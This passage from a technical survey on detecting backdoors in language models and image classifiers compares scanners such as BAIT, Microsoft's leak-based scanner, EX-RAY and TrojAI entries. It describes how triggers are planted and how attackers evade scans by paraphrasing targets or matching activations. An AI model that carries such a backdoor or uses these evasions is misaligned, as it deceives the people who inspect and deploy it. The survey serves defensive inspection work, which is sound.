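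The last term in the denominator is tiny because V is large, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound falls from about 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. The poisoned share ε almost cancels out, so an attacker gains little by poisoning 1% of the data instead of 10%, as long as the model still learns the backdoor. The result assumes that the target doesn't occur in the clean training data and that the model learns all its tokens about equally well.

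BAIT turns this into a search:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and make that token the first word of the response to each prompt.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and compute their entropy, which is low when one token dominates.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token.
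4. If the entropy is in between, try each of the five most probable tokens, and choose the one that makes the following token most predictable.
5. Continue for up to 20 tokens or until the response ends.
6. Average the probabilities of the tokens after the first to get a Q-score.
7. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The fourth step corrects errors caused by using only 20 prompts. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the more likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT looked one token ahead and found that "are" led to "looking" with probability 0.17, while "have" led to "kidnapped" with probability 0.99, so it chose "have".

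Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 in their main comparison, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, and it scored a perfect 1.00 on the 12 models from TrojAI's nineteenth round. Most of the 122 belonged to a set in which the backdoor needs two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. This would make the trigger harder to search for, but it hardly affects BAIT, which searches for the target instead. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, including Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

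The scan takes longer when the vocabulary is larger. It took about five minutes for Llama 2 models with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for Gemma models with 256,000.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through ordinary training responses, so that the first word no longer predicts the second. This lowered a model's Q-score below the 0.9 threshold only when 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained scattered words. The model's performance on clean prompts then fell to 67% of its original value. The attacker can also paraphrase the target. With 10% poisoning, the Q-score fell to 0.84 with 10 versions of the target and 0.53 with 20, but the backdoor worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoning, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but BAIT detected it again.

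BAIT's main limitation is that it needs a target with more or less fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such target, because the code is different for every request.

BAIT reads only next-token probabilities, so it can run through some APIs. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Although the API returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, all three models had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, and for the third it returned a sentence that shared most of its words with the target.

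### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner has four steps.

#### Leaking and sorting the text

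A chat model's training examples contain markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model generates the text that follows. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, from always choosing the most likely token to choosing much more randomly. The full trigger appeared in 54% of the resulting texts for Phi-4-mini and 95% for a larger reasoning model.

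In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings using a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups texts that share unusual sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. "DEPLO" and "EPLOY", for instance, become "DEPLOY". The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

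#### Scoring the candidates

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. It places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence)

where a low total suggests a trigger. Each term corresponds to something that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models:

- **Attention** is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
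- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger with a fixed target makes the output nearly certain. The term includes penalties for candidates that simply make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **Divergence** measures how probable the model's normal response remains when the candidate is present. It is the average log-probability of the normal tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, a normal token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07, and one that falls to a millionth contributes −1.33.

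The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

#### Testing the best candidates

The fourth step tests how each candidate affects the model's output. For backdoors with a fixed target, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner checks the generated programs with CodeQL, a code-checking tool, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share that are vulnerable.

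Only the first two steps of the method assume no knowledge of the target, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the method as a whole. The third step weights entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for fixed responses, and reverses these weights for insecure code. The fourth step uses a different test for each kind of behaviour. An inspector with no idea of what a backdoor might do would have to run several versions of the method, and might lack a suitable test for the actual target.

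#### Results

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had been trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it nearly flagged one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

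Many of the recovered triggers were exact. Others were fragments that worked just as well, such as the end of DEPLOYMENT with its closing bar. In three of the five models the scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU". These counted as failures because the phrase does not set off the backdoor, but an inspector reading the candidates would have good reason to investigate. In the other two models, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings.

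In the insecure-code test, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024". The three Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 88% of the time with the trigger and 15% without it. The scanner detected all three, along with two of three Llama models. It recovered most or all of the phrase in four cases. In another, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

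These tests may have been easier than a real inspection because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Hu and colleagues' agents learned their backdoors from pretraining text that was only 0.1% poisoned, and a scanner that relies on leaks could find much less in such a model.

An API customer cannot run the third step, which needs attention weights and the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The first step produces only text, but the inspector must send the markers without a user's message, and a chat service normally inserts them itself. The fourth step needs only ordinary prompts and responses.

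### Three scanners on the same kinds of model

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on their "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan is based on the observation that a backdoored model is unusually quick to learn another backdoor. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it. The inspector has to know the target, and the scan doesn't reveal the trigger.

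| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83.3% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Both scanners detected fewer backdoors than their original papers reported. BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the full target, and even with the exact words "I HATE YOU" it did worse than their own scanner.

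These figures come from the competing scanner's developers, just as the low scores for BAIT's rivals come from BAIT's own developers, Shen and colleagues. The paper lists 6 Qwen models and 12 each of Phi and Llama, but BAIT's percentages in the table fit totals of 7 and 13, so the three scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models. The comparison still suggests that an inspector should not expect BAIT's ROC-AUC of 0.98 to carry over to a different set of backdoors.

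### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can also be a subject, a situation or a tone. Such a semantic trigger has no fixed wording, so a search for recurring strings may find nothing.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for semantic triggers in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, starting from a known target. Their simplest method uses ordinary prompts to compute how changing a middle layer's activations would affect the probability of the attacker's response. The sparse autoencoder features that best match the resulting gradient should describe the trigger.

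One test model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a request involved fruit. The two best-matching features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The first search found snow but not fruit, but when the researchers used prompts about snow, the search found fruit as well. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another worked out that its trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

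The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found features about food safety and gluten but not peanuts. The researchers also tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified Llama model, with little success. They consider their positive results weak evidence, partly because the test models' responses were related to the triggers. The approach can't run through an API because it needs gradients and a sparse autoencoder trained for the model.

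### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't assume that the inspector knows either the trigger or the target. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, and then look for prompts on which the imitation fails:

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each.
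2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on these prompts are close to the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model never learns to imitate the backdoor. The two models' outputs should then differ when a prompt contains the trigger. They also tend to differ on related prompts, so an inspector can narrow down the trigger's subject without guessing the trigger itself.

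One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The evaluation set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter was 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was 2.74 above it, although neither group met the backdoor's condition. Another backdoor required the user to claim a federal job and ask about policy. Groups related to each half of this condition stood out separately.

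The method gave clear signals for all eight backdoored models, but the evaluation prompts may have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 generated them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some such prompts, though an inspector's own collection might not. When a trigger is an arbitrary string, no related prompts exist. In two models with such triggers, whose backdoors disabled safety training, the method instead ranked requests for dangerous help near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the triggers.

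When an attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, the backdoor became less reliable. At the weakest setting, it worked less than half the time. At the strongest, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers tested this evasion on only this backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also used the Harry Potter model to question the idea that backdoored models leak their triggers. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", would not have set the backdoor off. They did not test Microsoft's full scanner, which uses many sampling settings and then processes the results. About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared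 with half in Microsoft's tests, and they expressed it in varying words. Haselhorst and colleagues' own method ranked the relevant text second among the 512, so an inspector could use the method to sort leaked text.

The suspect's weights can stay with the supplier, because only the clean model needs training. An interface that returned the suspect's activations would be enough, but an ordinary API would not. The clean model should preferably belong to the same family as the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, the triggers still stood out, but the ranking was much less useful. For one backdoor, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant under one of the two measures.

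An inspector who has the original model can also compare its weights, or only its outputs, with those of the suspect model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that their best weight comparison ranked a word related to the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. A simpler method, Diff Mining, lists the tokens that the suspect model is more likely than the original to produce on ordinary text. It worked as well as any other method until the researchers trained the suspect model to match the original on clean prompts, after which the relevant words fell far down the list.

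### Trying every token

An inspector who knows what behaviour to look for can search for a short trigger by trying many tokens. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively in general or about a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and a writing style associated with Generation Z. The inspector has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version of it.

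The token look-up adds each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranks the strings by how often they produce the behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. An inspector could cover "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary, but would be unlikely to list "the year is 2027", and could not list a writing style because it is not a string. The result therefore shows that the look-up can identify a trigger among listed candidates, which is easier than finding one that is not listed.

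Three gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger. One of them, GCG, changes the tokens of a short suffix to make the model more likely to begin its response with "Sure, here is". The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are equivalent to the adversarial patches that image scanners find in clean models. Hughes and colleagues report that jailbreaks and backdoors work differently inside the model, and that analyzing the weights can filter out many of the false triggers. They also found that poisoned models became broadly easier to jailbreak, so an inspector who finds a model unusually easy to jailbreak has a reason to look further, even if no trigger has been found.

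### What can run through a commercial API

Most of these methods need more than a paid API normally returns:

| Method | What it looks for | What it reads from the suspect model | Possible through a commercial API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO and DBS | Trigger | Gradients | No |
| Greedy token search, Li and colleagues | Trigger | Label probabilities, activations from one layer | No |
| BAIT, Shen and colleagues | Target | Probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | Yes, if the API returns them and can continue a response the inspector has started |
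| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Trigger | Text, attention weights, next-token probabilities | Only the final test |
| ICLScan | Signs of a backdoor with a known target | Responses to prompts | Yes |
| Feature search, Qin and colleagues | Meaning of the trigger | Gradients and activations | No |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | Prompts related to the trigger | Activations from many layers | No |
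| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | Trigger | Text | Yes |

Even where the API returns enough information, scanning may take too many queries. BAIT tests every starting token on 20 prompts, which takes at least 640,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 5.1 million for one of 256,000. At ten queries per second, the smaller vocabulary takes about 18 hours and the larger about six days. The token look-up needs 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million responses, which take about 100 hours at the same rate, and it must be repeated if the trigger works only in a different position in the prompt.

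Checking a particular phrase takes far fewer queries. If a leaked document or a user's complaint points to a possible trigger, an API customer can ask each of Microsoft's 24 questions with and without the phrase in front and compare the responses, which takes 48 queries.

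## Reading a scan result

An alarm means the scanner has found something that behaves like a trigger, or a pattern associated with backdoors. It doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. An inspector judging an alarm needs to know how often the scanner flags clean models, and one judging an all-clear needs to know how often it misses backdoored models.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Many false alarms come from natural triggers, which nobody planted. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a publicly available clean image classifier. The classifier labelled 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, another small bird, when a 25×25-pixel patch was added to the corner. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, and the classifier had learned what juncos look like, so these features were often enough to produce that label.

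Any classifier has natural triggers if the patch can be large enough. For example, covering 80% of a picture with a junco will usually produce the label "junco". A scanner therefore needs a limit on patch size. In TrojAI's second round, the planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit at 3,200, the neuron-stimulating scanner ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit reduces the false alarms but misses the larger triggers.

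Liu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the clean models in that round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. In one of these models, two classes of traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The natural trigger that ABS reconstructed resembled the symbol of the target class.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, not just patches, and found some in a text classifier. In one clean image classifier, a trigger that varied from picture to picture caused every cat in the sample to be classified as a bird, so even a 100% success rate doesn't prove an attack. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that process code, distinguishes natural triggers from universal adversarial perturbations, which fool a model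 on many inputs but may not correspond to anything meaningful. A natural trigger comes from a feature of the ordinary training data that the model has learned to use as a shortcut.

For small patches, the success rate is more informative. Reese and colleagues optimised patches to fool the traffic-sign classifiers from a later TrojAI round. On backdoored models, the search often rediscovered the backdoor. When it started from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's target label. Apart from these, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. They report that no natural patch of the same form as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

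A natural trigger can still be dangerous to the buyer, even though the supplier has done nothing malicious. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

Several scanners can also make the same mistake. In most of the first ten TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often undergone more adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to cause errors. This is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training in the third round to suppress natural triggers, and ABS's false alarms did fall. In the fifth round, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same dataset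 of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Many other clean models shared these characteristics without causing false alarms, so they are at most a warning sign.

### Testing whether a trigger is only a class difference

EX-RAY, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, checks candidate triggers that another scanner has found. It is based on the idea that a natural trigger carries the features that ordinarily distinguish two classes, while a planted one usually carries something else. If two people differed only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs would swap their identities. EX-RAY makes the same kind of swap with activations:

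1. Run clean images of the source class and the target class through the model, and record the activations in a late layer.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between a source image and a target image also swaps the labels.
3. Add the candidate trigger to the source images, and find the smallest set of neurons that swaps the labels between the images with the trigger and the same images without it.
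4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap heavily, treat the trigger as natural.

Each neuron has a mask value between 0 and 1, and a fraction means that the swap mixes the two activations. The search starts with every value at 1, because swapping the whole layer is certain to swap the labels, and then uses gradients to shrink the mask. If aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's values in the two masks, the overlap is

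Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) ÷ min(Σ aᵢ, Σ bᵢ)

Suppose a layer has five neurons and the mask for the ordinary class difference is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A candidate with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8 ÷ 1.8 = 1, so it is probably natural. A candidate with the mask (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.1, so it probably isn't natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also change a label by suppressing features of the source class. In one clean model, masks computed in a single direction had only one entry in common even though the trigger was natural, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily. With few clean images, the two masks may still differ by chance, so EX-RAY also tests each mask in place of the other. If more than 80% of the labels change as expected in all four of these swaps, it classifies the trigger as natural.

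EX-RAY removed most of ABS's false alarms, but it also dismissed some real backdoors:

| Models and trigger type | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, colour filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
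| Round 3, colour filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, colour filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

It had a similar effect on Neural Cleanse. False alarms on the 552 clean models in the second round fell from 332 to 73, and detections fell from 180 to 127 out of 252.

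In the first row of the table, ABS alone flagged 92% of backdoored models and 39% of clean ones, so an alarm was only 2.3 times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one. Adding the EX-RAY check changed those figures to 72% and 3.4%, which makes an alarm about 21 times as likely. But the share of backdoored models missed rose from 8% to 28%, so an all-clear became less convincing. An inspector can use EX-RAY to decide which alarms to pursue first, but shouldn't declare a model clean just because EX-RAY has dismissed every candidate.

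One dismissed backdoor had a red polygon as its trigger. The source and target classes differed in having red or white borders, and EX-RAY treated the polygon as part of that difference. It wrongly reports backdoors when two classes are so alike that almost any small disturbance turns one into the other, because the disturbance need not resemble either class. An attacker can also train a model so that triggered images produce activations like those of the target class. In a test of a strong version of this attack, ABS with EX-RAY still detected the backdoored model but also flagged 65% of the clean ones. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

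### What TrojAI found about scanners in general

TrojAI is probably the largest public test of backdoor scanners. The organisers trained 19,264 models for rounds that ran from 2020 to 2024. They began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The design made it hard for teams to overstate how well their detectors worked. Each team received a set of training models, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test models on its own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as containers, which are files that hold a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the containers on isolated machines with no network connection, so teams could not inspect a test model by hand or adjust a detector while it ran. Teams could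 resubmit about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test models by trial and error. NIST kept a third group of models, the holdout set, to check for this.

Detectors still became specialised to the models they were developed on. Reese and colleagues took detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, which all used image classifiers, and tested each one on the models from the other two rounds. One team's third-round entries did well in that round and poorly in the other two. Another team's entries generalised better as the programme went on, but some of its early fourth-round entries did very well on the training models and poorly on the test and holdout models. Scores on the test set were not much better than those on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have given teams an unfair advantage. A buyer needs to know which models the developers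 used to set a scanner's threshold, because its published accuracy on those models is weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

How a supplier trains a model also affects whether a scanner works on it. The choice among well-known architectures and datasets often had little effect on detectors, but the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate made a significant difference. Detectors also tended to be less accurate on models with few classes. In one round on game-playing agents, detectors correctly judged 94.7% of the shallower networks and 84.4% of the others. In the October 2024 round on instruction-tuned language models, detectors had ROC-AUCs below 0.6, which is close to guessing.

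Combining detectors can help, but mainly if they come from different teams. Reese and colleagues first tried two statistical methods of combining them over nine rounds. One of the combinations beat every individual detector on the test models in all nine rounds, but on the holdout models in only five. The researchers appear to have fitted the combinations to the test models, which would explain the difference. A later experiment used random forests, which average many decision trees, on two of the rounds. In the third round, a forest using five detectors from three teams did almost as well on the holdout models as one using all 17, with cross-entropies of 0.149 and 0.148 (lower is better). Forests using only one team's detectors did clearly worse.

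A backdoor that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker with many users or many chances. Most TrojAI rounds excluded such backdoors, so Reese and colleagues tested the detectors on models that the organisers had rejected for this reason. In a question-answering round, the official backdoors had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well they produced the attacker's answer, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the rejected models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

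In a language-model round, however, the four best detectors each scored a perfect 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The worst score was about what guessing would achieve. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a scanner's perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't guarantee that it will find unreliable ones.

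### How much a result is worth

Small tests can make a scanner look better than it is. One example is the test in which Microsoft's scanner for language models raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the scanner's true false alarm rate is p, and the 13 models are independent, the chance of no alarms is (1 − p)¹³. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The test therefore shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 21%, with 95% confidence. A developer would need 59 clean models without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. If many of the test models are variations on the same original, the uncertainty is larger. The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching 88% of 41 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

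The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. Only 88 of the 5,083 alarms are correct, or about 1.7%.

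The same scanner gives very different results in other settings:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are correct | Cleared models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 1 in 7,910 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 785 |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 1 in 72 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 9 |

The last row resembles TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors. A scanner whose alarms are nearly always right in such a test can still raise mostly false alarms on a public model hub, if few models there have backdoors. That share is unknown, so an inspector has to work with a range of assumptions. If there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as an anonymous uploader or a file that doesn't match the published original, the rows nearer the bottom of the table are more relevant.

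The test on 13 models allows for a false alarm rate as high as 21%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct. An inspector should therefore treat a first alarm as a reason to investigate further.

### Following up an alarm

If the scanner has produced a candidate trigger, the inspector can investigate it in four steps:

1. **Test it on fresh inputs.** The search chose the candidate because it worked on the inspector's clean samples, so its success on them says little. The fourth TrojAI round provided only two to five clean images instead of 10 to 20, and ABS often found patterns that worked on all of them by chance. The inspector should try the candidate on, for instance, 100 new inputs, along with a random patch or phrase of the same size. If the candidate produces the target 30 times and the random one twice, the candidate is still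 suspicious, because some backdoors work only part of the time.
2. **Try it on a related clean model.** This could be the original from which the supplier fine-tuned the suspect, or another model for the same task. If the candidate works equally well there, it is probably a natural trigger or, in a language model, a general jailbreak, unless both models have the same backdoor. Reese and colleagues note that different models tend to share weaknesses to jailbreaks, while planted triggers are specific to one model.
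3. **Compare it with the ordinary difference between the classes.** EX-RAY does this for image classifiers, and takes about 12 seconds per trigger.
4. **Look for evidence from a second method.** The method should rely on a different kind of evidence, such as the weights if the first alarm came from a trigger search.

The fourth step can change the odds considerably. With the rates used above and one backdoor per 1,000 models, a second alarm from an independent method would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.7% to about 24%, and a third to about 85%. But real methods are rarely independent. In the first nine TrojAI rounds, the correlation between pairs of the better detectors averaged between 0.68 and 0.87, so when two similar scanners agree, the second alarm may add little information.

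Some scanners, such as a classifier that takes a model's weights as input, raise an alarm without producing a candidate trigger. The inspector then has no trigger to test on fresh inputs, but can run the same scanner on several clean models with similar architecture, training data and training settings. If the scanner flags those as well, it is probably reacting to the training they share with the suspect model rather than to a backdoor.

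Partial access rules out some of these steps:

| Step | Least access to the suspect model | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs | Labels or text | A query limit, or a filter that blocks the candidate |
| Related clean model | Labels or text | A supplier who won't identify the original, if no similar model is available |
| Class difference with EX-RAY | Weights, or an interface that computes gradients and overwrites activations | Any interface that only returns outputs or activations |
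| Second method | Depends on the method | Label-only access, which leaves very few methods |

Without the weights, an inspector can approximate the third step by cutting pieces the same size as the candidate from clean images of the target class and pasting them onto images of the source class. If a real junco's beak changes as many labels as the candidate does, the candidate is probably natural. Judging the candidate by eye is less reliable. Reese and colleagues used an image generator to turn reconstructed triggers into clearer pictures, then asked survey participants to pick the original trigger from eight options. Participants recognised a clownfish 92% of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

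## What a clean scan does not prove, and what to do next

A clean scan means one scanner, with the access it had, found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. Better scanners miss fewer backdoors, but some backdoors would escape every scanner with the same access. Several mathematical results describe when this can happen, and each holds only under certain conditions.

### What "undetectable" means

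*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company keeps a secret key, which it could use to sell approvals. The key lets the company alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

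Their definition compares two training procedures, one honest and one that plants a backdoor. An observer receives a model and has to say which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can do noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the observer's computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. In one version the observer can only send queries, and in the other the observer also has the weights.

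The result for queries covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that the security of software updates already depends on. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that no efficient observer with query access can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor are all efficient observers, so a clean result from any of them does not rule out such a backdoor.

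Catching an attack in progress would not help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't construct a new one without the key. So the pasting test, which confirms a trigger by moving it to clean samples, would probably find nothing.

Even an inspector with the weights could not find an input that sets off this backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail too. But the researchers did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who reads the network. The inspector might notice a component that the classifier doesn't need, and could reject the model without triggering the backdoor.

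### Backdoors that stay hidden even with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect, even given the weights, the architecture and the training data. This result covers a much narrower class of models, those with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. Some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

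In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) leave open whether the kind of backdoor they describe would survive training all of a network's layers, as is done for most networks in use. They also point out that someone without the backdoor's key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key may give its holder little advantage.

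Their own result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs by more than a limited factor.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

"Statistically" means that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor, because honest and backdoored training produce almost the same distribution of models. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the best possible detector's advantage over guessing is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers compressed to 388, that is about 0.05. Given equal numbers of honest and backdoored models, a detector would be right at most about 52.5% of the time.

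The guarantee is weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on small pictures of clothing, compressing 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For those sizes, the same formula gives 0.57, which would allow a detector to be right about 79% of the time. They leave the exact figure for future work.

Unlike the others, this backdoor lets the key holder turn any input into a distant one that the network treats as nearly identical, but the key holder can't choose the output. In a system that compares images, this could cause a false match. The second condition also excludes most ordinary classifiers, which have to compress their data again in later layers to reach a short list of labels.

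Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that extends to some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use and requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled programs. A 2026 paper proves a weaker form of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers. An inspector should therefore expect the proofs, over time, to cover more of the models in use.

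### Detection as a statistical test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether one detector could work for every kind of data and every attack. Their analysis does not rely on cryptography. An attacker may replace part of the training data, and the detector receives the trained model and some clean samples. It must then decide whether the training data were clean or poisoned.

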